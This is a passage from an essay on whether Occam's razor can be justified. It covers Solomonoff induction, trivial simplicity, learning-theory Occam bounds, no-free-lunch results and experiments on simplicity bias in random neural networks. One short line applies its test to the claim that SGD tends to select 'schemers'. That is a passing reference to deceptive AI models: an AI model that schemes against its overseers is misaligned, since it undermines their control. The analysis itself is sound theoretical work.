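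It is more reasonable to choose a machine based on earlier experience and then apply it to new data. An astronomer might use a language with built-in commands for calculating orbits because orbits have explained many earlier observations. Hypotheses about orbits would then have shorter programs and higher prior probabilities. This choice sensibly reflects what the astronomer has learned, but someone with different experience could reasonably use a different language.

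### Solomonoff's change of mind

Solomonoff at first looked for an objective choice of machine. He hoped to follow Carnap, who wanted logic alone to determine how strongly evidence supports a prediction. Sterkenburg reports that after giving up this search, Solomonoff treated the choice as prior information that a person puts into the method. *Algorithmic Probability* discusses subjectivity as a feature of Solomonoff's theory, alongside its completeness and incomputability.

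Carnap had made a similar change. In 1950 he favoured a single formula for inductive support, though he didn't claim that it was the only adequate one. By 1952 he had replaced it with a family of formulas that differ in the value of a number, λ. For a sequence of 0s and 1s, the probability that the next digit is a 1 is (number of 1s so far + λ/2) / (number of digits so far + λ). Setting λ to 2 gives Laplace's rule. After eight 1s in ten digits, the probability of another 1 is 0.75 if λ is 2, but only about 0.53 if λ is 100. A larger λ means that it takes more evidence to move someone away from even odds, and logic doesn't determine how large λ should be.

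## How Occam's razor can become true by definition

Someone who gives up looking for a natural machine can still claim that their prior favours simple hypotheses by defining "simpler" as "more probable in advance". This definition lets them make the claim about any prior. In *Simplicity arguments*, Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity and illustrates it with a murder in a town of a thousand people, all equally likely to be guilty.

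### A thousand suspects

Half of the 1,000 townspeople are men, so the hypothesis that the murderer is a man has a probability of 1/2. One bit of evidence would establish it, because halving the suspects once can leave only the men. If eight of the men have brown hair and a dog, the hypothesis that the murderer is one of them has a probability of 1/125. Establishing it would take about seven bits, because it takes about seven halvings to get from 1,000 suspects to eight.

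We counted suspects to get the probability of each hypothesis, then calculated the number of bits from that probability. Saying that "a man" is more probable because it is simpler, meaning that it needs fewer bits, therefore only restates that it is more probable.

The example is convincing partly because the less probable hypothesis also takes longer to state. It only adds details to the other one, so no prior could make it more probable. Other hypotheses about the same town show that a longer hypothesis doesn't always have more bits.

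| Hypothesis | Suspects it covers | Bits needed | Words needed to state it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The murderer is a man | 500 | 1 | 5 |
| The murderer is on this arbitrary list of 500 names | 500 | 1 | more than 500, with the names |
| The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog | 8 | about 7 | 11 |
| The mayor is the murderer | 1 | about 10 | 5 |

The arbitrary list is exactly as simple as "a man" when we measure in bits, and the mayor's guilt is the most complex hypothesis in the table. But the mayor's guilt is as simple as "a man" when we count words, so someone who applied Occam's razor that way would see no reason to think the murderer more likely to be a man than to be the mayor. They would be wrong about this town. The razor therefore makes a real claim when we measure simplicity in words, whereas it can't be wrong about any town when we measure simplicity in bits.

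Trivial simplicity also changes with the prior. If a detective gives the mayor's guilt a prior probability of 1/2, the same hypothesis needs one bit instead of ten. So trivial simplicity can't help anyone choose a prior, because they need a prior to calculate it. Carlsmith thinks that people who take Occam's razor for granted can easily confuse it with trivial simplicity, which he calls "some combination of trivial and misleading".

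### Every prior has a matching code

Trivial simplicity can look more substantial when people describe it in terms of codes. In Bédard's horse race, the best codeword for an outcome of probability p has about −log₂ p digits. The same rule turns any prior into a code in which more probable hypotheses have shorter descriptions.

To see why, suppose that no codeword is the beginning of another. A codeword of three binary digits then uses up the 1/8 of all strings that start with it, and a codeword of one digit uses up half. A hypothesis with a probability of 1/8 gets a codeword of three digits, so it uses up a share of the strings equal to its probability. The probabilities add up to at most 1, so there is room for every hypothesis. If −log₂ p isn't a whole number, we round it up, which makes the codeword longer, so it uses up fewer strings.

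This works even for a prior that favours long programs. Take four programs whose probabilities rise with their length:

| Length of program | Prior probability | Codeword | Length of codeword |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 1/8 | 111 | 3 |
| 20 digits | 1/8 | 110 | 3 |
| 30 digits | 1/4 | 10 | 2 |
| 40 digits | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The longest program has the shortest codeword, so someone with this prior can truthfully say that it gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, if "descriptions" means codewords and not programs. Under this prior, the 10-digit program is only a quarter as probable as the 40-digit one. If probability halved with each extra digit of program, the 10-digit program would be about a billion times as probable as the 40-digit one.

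The conversion also works in reverse. Sterkenburg (2018) therefore points out in *Universal prediction* that calling a string simple relative to some code just means that the corresponding probability distribution fits the string well.

The same is true of methods of prediction. Imagine a predictor that treats 0 and 1 as equally likely for the first digit, and then always gives a probability of 3/4 to a change from the previous digit. In its matching code, the string 0101010101 takes about 4.7 bits and a run of ten 0s takes 19 bits. No ten-digit string has a longer description than the run of 0s, which most people would call one of the simplest. Since every predictor favours simplicity in some code, Sterkenburg concludes that advice to weight hypotheses by simplicity is meaningless without some guidance about which codes are legitimate.

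### Why very long programs must be improbable

A defender of the razor might answer that, whatever code we use, we can't avoid some preference for short programs. There are infinitely many programs, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. This argument has a short proof:

1. Suppose that 101 programs each had a probability of 0.01 or more. Their probabilities would add up to at least 1.01, which is impossible.
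2. So at most 100 programs can have a probability of 0.01 or more.
3. If there are any such programs, one of them is at least as long as all the others. Every program longer than that one has a probability below 0.01.

The same reasoning works for any other threshold. At most a million programs can have a probability of one in a million or more, so beyond some length every program is less probable than that. So under any prior, the probabilities of programs must shrink towards zero as programs get longer.

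This is true but much weaker than Occam's razor, because it allows the probabilities to rise over any finite range of lengths. For example, we could give half of the total probability to programs of up to 1,000 digits, with each program's share proportional to its length. A 1,000-digit program would then be 100 times as probable as a 10-digit program. We could divide the other half among the longer programs, giving each length half the total probability of the previous length. The probabilities would fall from 1,001 digits onwards, as the proof requires.

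The choice of 1,000 is arbitrary. The proof would still hold if the probabilities rose up to a million digits, or up to the length of the longest program anyone will ever write. But then every comparison people actually make between theories would favour the longer one.

The proof also doesn't depend on ordering programs by length. If we list all programs in any order, those far enough down the list must be improbable, even if a million-digit program comes first and a ten-digit program comes billionth. The result follows from having infinitely many hypotheses, and would hold even in a world where the complicated ones were usually true.

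### The argument that Solomonoff's theory justifies the razor

A more ambitious defence uses the theorem that Solomonoff's predictor converges to the truth. In their textbook, Li and Vitányi write that "compression is almost always the best strategy" in predictions of Solomonoff's kind. Sterkenburg reconstructs the argument behind such statements as follows:

1. Predictors that use a universal distribution favour simplicity, because they give more probability to data with short programs.
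2. These predictors are reliable in essentially every case.
3. So predictors that favour simplicity are reliable in essentially every case.

If this worked, it would justify the razor without circularity. A preference for short programs is a feature of how predictors work, and from it we would derive a guarantee that they find the truth.

Sterkenburg objects that "essentially every case" means every case where the data come from a computable source. To show that preferring short programs amounts to the same assumption, he uses Wood, Sunehag and Hutter's result that the universal distributions are exactly the mixtures of all the semi-computable hypotheses with semi-computable weights. This result, which he calls a representation theorem, lets us describe these predictors as considering every semi-computable hypothesis, without mentioning programs or their lengths.

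Sterkenburg writes that "we got out what we put in, after all", because on this description the argument shows that predictors which assume a computable source are reliable when the source is computable.

Any Bayesian predictor has a guarantee like this. Suppose we list some endless sequences that have no program shorter than a million digits, and give each a positive weight. A predictor that uses this mixture gives weight only to complicated sequences, but it will still converge to the truth if the true sequence is on the list, and that sequence's weight limits the predictor's total loss in the usual way. So the guarantee comes from including the truth among the hypotheses, not from favouring simple ones.

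### Replacing the fair coin

The usual definition of the universal distribution seems to build in a preference for short programs, because a fair coin is more likely to produce a particular short program than a particular long one. Sterkenburg (2015), in *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability*, proves that we can replace the fair coin with any computable source of random digits that meets two conditions. The source must give no single endless sequence a positive probability, and it must give a positive probability to each prefix the machine uses to imitate another machine. Taken over all the universal machines that meet the second condition, such a source gives exactly the same set of universal distributions as the fair coin does.

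For example, we could use a biased coin that gives a 1 with probability 0.9. The one-digit input 0 then has a probability of 0.1, while the ten-digit input 1111111111 has a higher probability, about 0.35. The resulting predictors are still the same as before.

The proof works by changing the machine to make up for the change of coin. Suppose a universal machine starts to imitate machine A when it reads a 1. With the biased coin, A gets a weight of 0.9. To give A the same weight with a fair coin, we can build a universal machine with prefixes for A of 1, 2, 3, 6, 7 digits and so on. Their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/64, 1/128 and so on, which add up to 0.9. We also have to adapt A so that it produces the same outputs from fair coin tosses as it did from biased ones, which Sterkenburg shows is always possible.

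On any one fixed machine, it matters whether the coin is fair, and a fair coin favours short programs. A defender of the razor can therefore correctly object that the theorem concerns the whole set of machines. But the argument for the razor was also about all the universal distributions, and it included no reason to prefer one machine to another.

The weights in the mixture are just as flexible, because the predictions don't determine them. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives an example, which we can make concrete with three hypotheses: every digit is 0, every digit is 1, or a single fair coin toss decided between these two sequences. Someone who gives each hypothesis a weight of 1/3 will always make the same predictions as someone who gives 1/2 to each of the first two and nothing to the coin toss.

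The universal distribution contains many hypotheses like the coin toss, which are mixtures of the others. Hutter argued that the best weights are 2^(−K(i)), which favour hypotheses whose numbers have short programs. He reasoned that no other semi-computable weights can exceed them by more than a constant factor. But Sterkenburg proves that we can write every universal distribution with weights that have this property, and also with computable weights, which lack it. Someone who likes simplicity can choose the first way of writing the distribution, but the predictions are the same either way.

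The prior that favours longer programs up to 1,000 digits also fits this pattern. If each program describes one semi-computable hypothesis, and the programs together cover all such hypotheses, then the prior gives every hypothesis a positive, computable weight. The mixture is therefore a universal distribution on some machine, so by the argument's own standard it "favours simplicity" and is reliable in essentially every case.

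### Whether the argument can be repaired

Calling this proof circular might seem unfair, because no mathematical proof yields more than its premises contain. Sterkenburg takes this reply seriously. He quotes the statistician S. L. Zabell, who accepted that all mathematics is in a sense tautologous but thought it useful for translating some assumptions into "others more palatable". On this view, it is a discovery that a preference for short programs amounts to an assumption of computability.

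But this justifies the razor only if the shortness of programs is a natural kind of simplicity, and not just another name for the assumption. One reason to doubt that it is natural is that universal distributions, which all have the same guarantee, can also be described without mentioning short programs. Sterkenburg also notes that some predictors that aren't universal distributions have the same guarantee, so a preference for short programs isn't necessary for reliability.

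A defender could restrict the argument to a few natural machines, but would then need a way to identify them. Sterkenburg also points out that the convergence theorem covers unnatural machines. Müller's U_bad prints a million particular coin tosses when it reads a single 0, yet a predictor based on it is just as certain to converge to a computable source as one based on U_nice. To show that natural simplicity makes predictors reliable, we would need a stronger theorem that holds for the natural machines and fails for the others.

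The limit on total loss is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave the correct hypothesis in advance. It is lower for hypotheses with short programs only because the predictor gave them more probability. A predictor that favours long programs loses less when a long program is right, so we would need some other reason to expect short programs to be right more often.

### Assuming that the world is a random program

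Lang offers such a reason, and it is the best reply available to defenders of the razor. He assumes that a universal machine runs a program that produces the history of our world. Since we don't know which program it is, we assume that tosses of a fair coin determined its digits.

The coin tosses determine the program, which then prints the history. The machine will therefore often produce regular histories, because a short program can print a pattern forever. If the coin tosses determined the history directly, then after a thousand 0s the next digit would still be equally likely to be 0 or 1, and we could never learn anything from the past.

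On this assumption, the program's prefix encodes a world's laws, which may involve chance, and the remaining digits generate a history that follows them. If each set of laws has only one code, a given set with a 100-digit code comes up about a million times as often as one with a 120-digit code. So worlds with simple laws are more probable in advance.

Code length is more than trivial simplicity, because we can count the digits in a code without knowing how probable the laws are, and because the assumption that produces the probabilities could be false. But if we assume only that our world is computable, meaning that some program produces it, we have no reason to expect a short program. The preference for short codes comes from the further assumption that the program's digits are random, and someone who doubts Occam's razor can doubt that assumption for the same reasons.

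The result also depends on the machine. If our world came from a random program on U_bad, there would be a better than even chance that its history started with Müller's million coin tosses. So we can't work out what to expect from "the world is a random program" until someone specifies the machine. Lang accepts this and points out that the probabilities of sets of laws can change by more than any constant factor between machines. For instance, a machine might accept a program only if it contains the code for its laws twice. The probability of laws whose only code had 100 digits would then fall from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰⁰, and with 1,000 digits it would fall from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻²⁰⁰⁰.

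Treating the digits as fair coin tosses is a further choice. Solomonoff defended it by saying that we have no reason in advance to prefer one input to another of the same length. But this principle depends on how we write the inputs. If we replace every 1 with 10 and leave every 0 as it is, some programs that had the same length will have different lengths, so the principle will no longer make them equally probable.

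Laws can also be probable without having a short code. Suppose a set of laws requires an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and a code needs 100 digits for the laws and 50 more for the coordinates. Each code has a probability of 2⁻¹⁵⁰, but there are 2⁵⁰ of them, one for each choice, and they all produce the same laws. Their probabilities add up to 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same as if the coordinates had needed no digits.

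That seems sensible, since an arbitrary choice of coordinates shouldn't make a theory less likely. But to keep the connection with simplicity, Lang extends "simpler" to mean "easier to stumble into by chance". He assumes that our world came about by chance in this way, so laws that are easier to stumble into are more probable by definition. "Simpler laws are more probable" then adds nothing to the assumption. For finite strings, a theorem shows that the length of the shortest program determines the total probability up to a constant factor. This could restore the connection with length, but Lang thinks the theorem probably fails for sets of laws.

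He also notes that we can predict well without assuming that our world's program was chosen at random. Even if an adversary had chosen it to make prediction hard, Solomonoff's predictor would eventually succeed, as long as the program's output was computable. This supports Sterkenburg's view that reliability comes from computability. Lang regards the random program as "just a useful model", partly because the choice of machine seems unnatural to him. He is also unsure whether our universe is discrete or computed at all.

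### A test for claims about simplicity

When someone says that a hypothesis is more probable because it is simpler, we can ask whether they measured its simplicity without using the probabilities. We can check this by imagining two people with different priors who apply the same measure to the same hypotheses. If their priors alone could make them disagree about which hypothesis is simpler, the measure is trivial.

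Everyone who applies Jeffreys's rule to an equation gets the same score, however likely they think it is to be true, so the rule passes the test. The number of bits in the murder case fails, because the detective who suspects the mayor gets a different number from everyone else.

If we measure simplicity by program length, Occam's razor avoids being true by definition as long as we name the machine before deciding which hypotheses are probable. Requiring only that a hypothesis be short on some universal machine isn't enough, because we can find a machine to suit almost any prior. For the same reason, we should be suspicious if someone names a machine only after seeing which hypotheses it favours.

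The test also applies to claims about training. If most of the initial probability is on schemers, the hypothesis that SGD selects one is simple only in the trivial sense that Carlsmith warns about. The number of parameters a network uses to encode its goals, however, doesn't depend on anyone's prior.

A measure can pass this test and still be a bad guide to the truth. The number of words in a hypothesis passes, but it gave no reason to suspect the 500 men more than the mayor. Even with an independent measure, we still need evidence or a proof that hypotheses that score well on it are more often true.

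## What learning theory proves about preferring simple hypotheses

Learning theory is the mathematical study of how well rules found in a sample work on new cases. One of its theorems seems to connect short hypotheses with true ones. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Scott Aaronson (2011) writes that the theorem "comes closer than one might have thought possible" to justifying Occam's razor mathematically, if the razor means preferring shorter hypotheses.

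### How a wrong rule can fit by luck

Suppose we want a rule that labels emails as spam or not spam. We have some correctly labelled examples, and we assume that these and all future emails are independent random draws from the same source. A rule's error is the probability that it mislabels the next email.

A rule with an error of 1% labels 1,000 examples correctly with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If we test a hundred such rules, the chance that any of them gets a perfect score is below 0.5%. But if we test a million, we should expect about 43 perfect scores. A perfect score is therefore stronger evidence that a rule is accurate if we chose only a few rules to test, and chose them before seeing the examples.

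### The Occam bound

We can also test infinitely many hypotheses if we give each hypothesis h a weight P(h) in advance, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The Occam bound states that, with probability at least 1 − d, every hypothesis that fits all m examples satisfies:

error of h ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / m

Here d is the risk we accept of drawing misleading examples. The proof has three steps:

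1. Let b be the right-hand side for a particular hypothesis. If its error is greater than b, it fits all m examples with probability at most (1 − b)ᵐ.
2. This is at most exp(−bm), which equals d × P(h) when we substitute the value of b.
3. Adding these up, the probability that any hypothesis fits all the examples despite having an error above its own limit is at most d times the sum of the weights, and so at most d.

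We bring in description length by choosing a code and giving each hypothesis with an n-bit codeword the weight 2⁻ⁿ. With 10,000 examples and d = 0.05, a 100-bit hypothesis has ln(1/P(h)) = 69.3 and ln(1/d) = 3.0, so its error is at most 72.3/10,000, or about 0.7%.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the bound for hypotheses that mislabel some of the examples. In this version, the error can exceed the share of examples mislabelled by at most the square root of half the right-hand side above.

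| Length of description | Largest error if it fits every example | Largest excess error if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits | 0.7% | 6 percentage points |
| 1,000 bits | 7% | 19 percentage points |
| 10,000 bits | 69% | 59 percentage points |

A 69% limit on the error rate is useless, because guessing is wrong only half the time. The limit should be useless for a rule that merely memorises the labels. If coin tosses had determined the 10,000 labels, any rule that fitted them would almost certainly need about 10,000 bits or more, in any code we had fixed beforehand.

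### The same hypothesis in a different code

Suppose a spam filter has a 100-bit codeword. Before drawing any examples, we swap it with the 1,000-bit codeword of another hypothesis. The filter labels every email as it did before, so its true error is the same. But if it fits all 10,000 examples, we can now guarantee only that its error is at most 7%, instead of 0.7%. The other hypothesis would get the 0.7% guarantee if it fitted them. The proof is equally valid for both codes, so it can't show that either one measures simplicity correctly.

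Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David present a result of this kind as a justification of the razor in a textbook that Sterkenburg (2026) discusses in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. They then conclude that "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses", and that what matters is choosing the language independently of the examples.

The proof requires us to fix the weights before we draw the examples. If we chose the code afterwards, we could give a one-bit codeword to a rule that memorises 10,000 coin tosses. The formula would then give an upper limit of 0.04% on the rule's error, although the rule would mislabel about half of all new cases.

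The invariance theorem limits how much the choice between two given languages matters. If one language can run another's programs with a c-bit interpreter, switching to it weakens the guarantee by at most 0.693c/m, where m is the number of examples. Tromp's 829-bit interpreter would weaken it by up to 5.7 percentage points with 10,000 examples, but only 0.06 points with a million. As before, the difference between languages has no limit if we allow contrived ones.

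### Herrmann's objection and the reply

The bound also works for long programs if there are few of them. If we choose 1,024 programs in advance and give them equal weights, any that fits all 10,000 examples has an error of at most about 0.1%, whether the programs have ten digits or a million. An earlier paper also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg 2023) traces this point to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that he would have got identical results with any other set containing the same number of hypotheses. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*, a note by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives a similar argument using a sparse set of programs, most of them very long.

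The philosopher Daniel Herrmann concludes in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020) that such results don't support the razor at all. He responds to a 1987 theorem by Anselm Blumer and colleagues about "Occam algorithms", which are fast methods for finding a hypothesis that fits the examples and isn't too much longer than the true one. Herrmann proves a parallel theorem for a method that considers only the most complex hypotheses. He argues that if the original theorem justified Occam's razor, his own would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor".

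In *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025) reply that his method often can't exist. If descriptions can be any length, there is no longest one, and so no set of the most complex hypotheses. We could instead consider every hypothesis above some minimum length, but there would usually be too many for the bound to be useful. For example, there are 2^(2²⁰) rules that give a yes-or-no answer to each string of 20 binary digits, and leaving out the short ones hardly changes the total. To guarantee an error of at most 1%, the bound would require about 73 million examples, although there are only about a million different strings.

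They also disagree about whether the true hypothesis will be in the set. A small set of million-digit programs chosen at random would give a strong guarantee if one of them fitted the examples, but almost certainly none would. Herrmann thinks Occam algorithms have a similar problem, because we must assume that the set contains something close enough to the truth. Keinath-Esmail and Louis answer that an Occam algorithm's length limit is never below the length of the true hypothesis, so the set always includes it. In practice, we can start with short descriptions and raise the limit until the set includes the true hypothesis. With a small set of long programs, we would need to know in advance which ones to include.

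This is a good reason to search in some order, but not to think any one order is objectively correct. Keinath-Esmail and Louis accept that any other whole-number quantity with an obvious minimum could replace length. The exchanged codewords above would do equally well. They also accept that length depends on the language, and add that the language can determine whether we can learn at all. For some logical rules, finding one that fits is extremely hard computationally in one notation but feasible in another.

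Herrmann had also complained that the theorem proves the wrong direction, since it would be more interesting to show that an Occam algorithm can learn whatever we can learn efficiently. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved this in 1990 for many sets of hypotheses. But Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that this shows only that an Occam algorithm exists, not that it's better than other methods. They agree with Herrmann that none of these results gives us a reason to believe simpler hypotheses, and defend Occam algorithms only as useful tools.

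### Simple sets of hypotheses

Sterkenburg defends a preference for simpler sets of hypotheses. He measures a set's simplicity by its VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of examples that the set can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "emails with more than t words are spam" can label any one email either way. But none of them can label a short email as spam and a longer one as not spam, so the set's VC dimension is 1.

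If a set of hypotheses has a finite VC dimension, then with enough examples, how well any hypothesis in the set does on them is a reliable guide to how well it will do on new cases. There is no such guarantee if the dimension is infinite. The dimension doesn't depend on how we write the hypotheses, so it measures a kind of simplicity that is independent of language.

However, VC dimension doesn't give a realist what they need, because it doesn't rank individual hypotheses. A set containing a single rule has the lowest possible VC dimension, however complicated that rule is. VC dimension can also conflict with other ideas of simplicity. The sine curves sin(ax) have only one adjustable number, a, but the set of rules based on them has infinite VC dimension.

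In the 2026 paper, Sterkenburg argues that it is sensible to trade some fit for simplicity even if we don't believe the truth is simple, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Suppose we arrange hypotheses in 100 nested sets, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and penalise hypotheses that appear only in the larger sets. If the best hypothesis is in the 25th set, the guaranteed margin of error is about half what it would be with no penalty. If the best hypothesis appears only in the last set, the margin is 2 or 3 per cent wider than with no penalty.

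Sterkenburg offers this argument as an answer to the philosopher John Norton, who holds that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for background facts about the subject. The argument is a good reason to use some ordering. But Sterkenburg accepts that the theory doesn't specify which ordering to use, so Norton can still say that background facts determine whether we chose well.

None of these guarantees helps us choose between green and grue. They apply to new cases from the same source as the examples, but every emerald in our sample was observed before midnight, and the two hypotheses differ only on emeralds observed later.

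### No free lunch

The bound applies when a short hypothesis fits the examples, but it doesn't specify how often that happens. Under the assumptions of the "no free lunch" theorems, it almost never happens.

Suppose there are only four possible emails, A, B, C and D, and we know that A and B are spam. One learner expects the pattern to continue and labels C and D as spam, while a contrarian learner labels both as not spam.

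| Truth about C and D | Correct labels, pattern-follower | Correct labels, contrarian |
|---|---|---|
| Both are spam | 2 | 0 |
| Only C is spam | 1 | 1 |
| Only D is spam | 1 | 1 |
| Neither is spam | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If the four possibilities are equally probable, both learners get half the labels right on average, and so does any other learner. David Wolpert proved the general version in 1996. Goldblum and colleagues illustrate how strong the assumption of equal probability is with a sequence of a million 1s. If all sequences are equally probable, the next digit is still as likely to be 0 as 1.

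*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) tested a learner with no preference among hypotheses. The learner was given the correct labels for 64 of the 128 possible inputs, then chose at random among the 2⁶⁴ rules that fitted them. It did no better than chance on the other 64 inputs.

The Occam bound still holds if all labellings are equally probable, but it would hardly ever be useful, because short hypotheses would hardly ever fit the data. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ways to label 10,000 examples, and at most 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses with 100-bit codewords, so the probability that any of them fits is at most 2⁻⁹⁹⁰⁰.

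### Real data are not random

Goldblum and colleagues reply that the data people use are nothing like this. They compressed a large collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, including the program needed to decompress it. After they shuffled the data, the same method compressed it only to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the text. If the original data had been uniformly random, the probability of compressing them to 393 megabytes would have been less than 1 in 10^1,292,913,987. They also compressed speech recordings, and used trained neural networks to compress the labels in several collections of images and tables. They argue that such data sets share enough structure for one learning method with a preference for simplicity to work on many problems.

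This argument doesn't need simplicity realism, because it doesn't require any single language to be the correct one. The measurements of the reviews and recordings are relative to the programming language Python, but any ordinary language would give the same result. The probability above corresponds to a saving of more than 500 megabytes. By the invariance theorem, the reviews could look random only in a language that needed an interpreter of at least that size to run Python programs. So the argument relies on a fact about our world that holds across a wide range of languages.

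But we learned this fact by examining data, so it can't justify a prior we hold before seeing any evidence. Someone who doubts that past patterns will continue can also doubt that the next data set will be compressible.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis think the important question is why the data we care about are so simple. A realist might answer that the world is objectively simple. Or the data may be simple because people choose problems in which they can find patterns. Sterkenburg cites a textbook suggestion that we tend to ignore problems for which Occam's razor doesn't hold.

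The finding also can't settle close comparisons. A saving of 500 megabytes rules out the hypothesis that the reviews are random, but it gives us no reason to prefer the shorter of two programs that print the same data and differ in length by ten bits, as in the choice between fundamental physics and a Game of Life.

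## Experiments with random programs and neural networks

Goldblum and colleagues measured how compressible real data are. Whether a learning method prefers simple rules is a separate question, and researchers have studied it with the same basic experiment on tiny Turing machines and on neural networks:

1. Choose programs or network parameters at random.
2. Run each one and record its output.
3. Count how often each output appears.
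4. Compare the counts with a measure of complexity chosen without looking at them.

Without the independent measure in step 4, the result would be true by definition.

A very small network shows why some patterns of outputs are more common than others. Suppose the network takes a string of seven binary digits and has one weight for each position. It adds up the weights of the positions that hold a 1 and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero, and "no" otherwise. If we tossed a coin to choose the output for each of the 128 possible inputs, the chance of getting "no" every time would be 1 in 2¹²⁸. But if we choose the weights at random, each as likely to be negative as positive, the chance is 1 in 128, because the network outputs "no" for every input whenever all seven weights are negative.

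Mingard and colleagues cite a proof that a network of this kind produces every possible number of "yes" answers equally often, whereas choosing each answer by coin toss almost always gives about 64 "yes" answers. A rule that nearly always gives the same answer is easy to describe, so this network is biased towards some simple rules before any training.

### Small Turing machines

Hector Zenil, Jean-Paul Delahaye, Fernando Soler-Toscano and colleagues have run the experiment on Turing machines small enough to list. A machine with five states and two symbols needs ten rules, one for each combination of state and symbol. Under a common definition, each rule writes a digit, then either halts, or moves left or right and switches to one of the five states. That gives 22 options for each rule and 22¹⁰ (about 27 trillion) machines. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions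 of Small Turing Machines* (2012) approximates how often each string appears among their outputs.

At the time, nobody knew how long a five-state machine could run before halting, so the researchers used theory and experiment to choose a cutoff. They assumed that any machine still running after the cutoff would never halt.

Researchers convert the frequency of each output string into an estimate of its Kolmogorov complexity. A string that makes up one in 1,024 outputs, for example, gets an estimate of 10 bits. This is useful for short strings, which ordinary compression programs handle badly. But we can't use these estimates to show that simple strings are more common, because the estimates come from the frequencies. A more informative test is whether different sets of machines rank the strings in the same way.

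The 2012 work found similar distributions for its five-state machines and for a smaller set. The larger set includes the smaller one, but the overlap is too small to explain the similarity. For instance, there are about 11 billion four-state machines, or one for every 2,400 five-state machines.

An earlier work, *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences* (2007), compared two-state Turing machines with simple cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to the values of their neighbours. The researchers cut the outputs into short strings and counted how often each string appeared. For four-digit strings, the two systems gave similar frequencies. Each system also gave similar frequencies to strings that should be about equally complex, such as 0001, its reverse 1000, and 1110, which swaps the 0s and 1s of 0001.

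This agreement covers very little, since there are only 16 strings of four binary digits, and they form just six groups if we ignore reversals and swapping 0s and 1s. Part of the grouping also follows from the design, because a complete list of Turing machines includes a mirror image of each machine, which moves left whenever the original moves right and so prints the reversed string. A string and its reverse will therefore be equally common even if frequency has nothing to do with simplicity. The order of the six groups is better evidence than the grouping.

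Even perfect agreement on that order would be weak evidence for simplicity realism, because people designed both systems to work in small steps that each depend on one or a few neighbouring cells. If we swapped 0000 and 0110 in the outputs of the same Turing machines, as one of Müller's renamings does, 0110 would become as common as 0000 is now.

The 2007 work also reports that data from several real-world sources have roughly the same distribution, and presents this as support for the idea that nature performs computations. A weaker assumption could explain some of the similarity. If each digit in a source has a 3/4 chance of repeating the one before, then 0000 has a probability of about 21% and 0101 less than 1%. Many natural records have this kind of repetition, whatever produces them.

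### Neural networks with random parameters

The most thorough experiments on neural networks are in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, which Chris Mingard, Henry Rees, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis published in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Their networks take seven binary digits and output 0 or 1. We can write any rule for doing this as a string of 128 digits by listing its outputs for the 128 possible inputs in numerical order. With two-digit inputs, for example, the string 0110 stands for the rule "output 1 if the digits differ". There are 2¹²⁸ rules for seven-digit inputs, or about 3 × 10³⁸.

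The experiments measure a rule's complexity with a method related to the Lempel–Ziv algorithms in common file-compression programs. It reads the string that represents the rule from left to right and counts the new patterns. A string of 128 zeros has almost none, while the results of 128 coin tosses have many. This measure stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, and it doesn't depend on how often a network produces the rule.

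The networks have ten layers of 40 units. Each unit adds up weighted signals from the previous layer. Before passing on the total, a ReLU unit replaces it with zero if it is negative, and a tanh unit squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1. The researchers drew 100 million random parameter settings and recorded which rule each one produced.

For ReLU networks, earlier work by Valle-Pérez and colleagues had found that the probability of a rule f stays below a limit that falls exponentially with its complexity:

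P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the Lempel–Ziv complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network and the measure but not on the rule. Each extra unit of complexity therefore reduces the limit by the same factor. The result hardly changes if the random parameters come from a wider or narrower range.

Image data show a similar imbalance. Mingard's blog post *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* describes a small network that labels 100 pictures of handwritten digits as odd or even. If all labellings were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Across ten million random settings of the network, the most common labellings appeared up to 5% of the time.

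### Why the strength of the preference matters

A network can be much more likely to produce any given simple rule than any given complex one and still produce complex rules almost every time, because there are so many more of them. The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. The table compares two possible networks, one that gives each rule a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ and one with a slightly weaker bias towards simplicity, where the probability is proportional to 2^(−0.8K).

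| Complexity K | Number of rules | Relative total probability, 2⁻ᴷ each | Relative total probability, 2^(−0.8K) each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2²⁰ | 1 | 16 |
| 60 | 2⁶⁰ | 1 | 4,096 |
| 100 | 2¹⁰⁰ | 1 | about 1 million |

In the first network, the bias toward simple rules exactly cancels the growth in the number of rules as complexity increases, so every level of complexity is equally likely. The second network is still 2⁶⁴ times as likely to produce a particular rule of complexity 20 as a particular rule of complexity 100. But there are so many more rules of complexity 100 that the network is about 65,000 times as likely to produce one of them as to produce any rule of complexity 20.

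*A brief note on simplicity bias* warns that readers of Mingard's posts can miss this difference. Even if each simple rule is more probable than each complex rule, a random network doesn't necessarily have a high probability of carrying out a simple rule.

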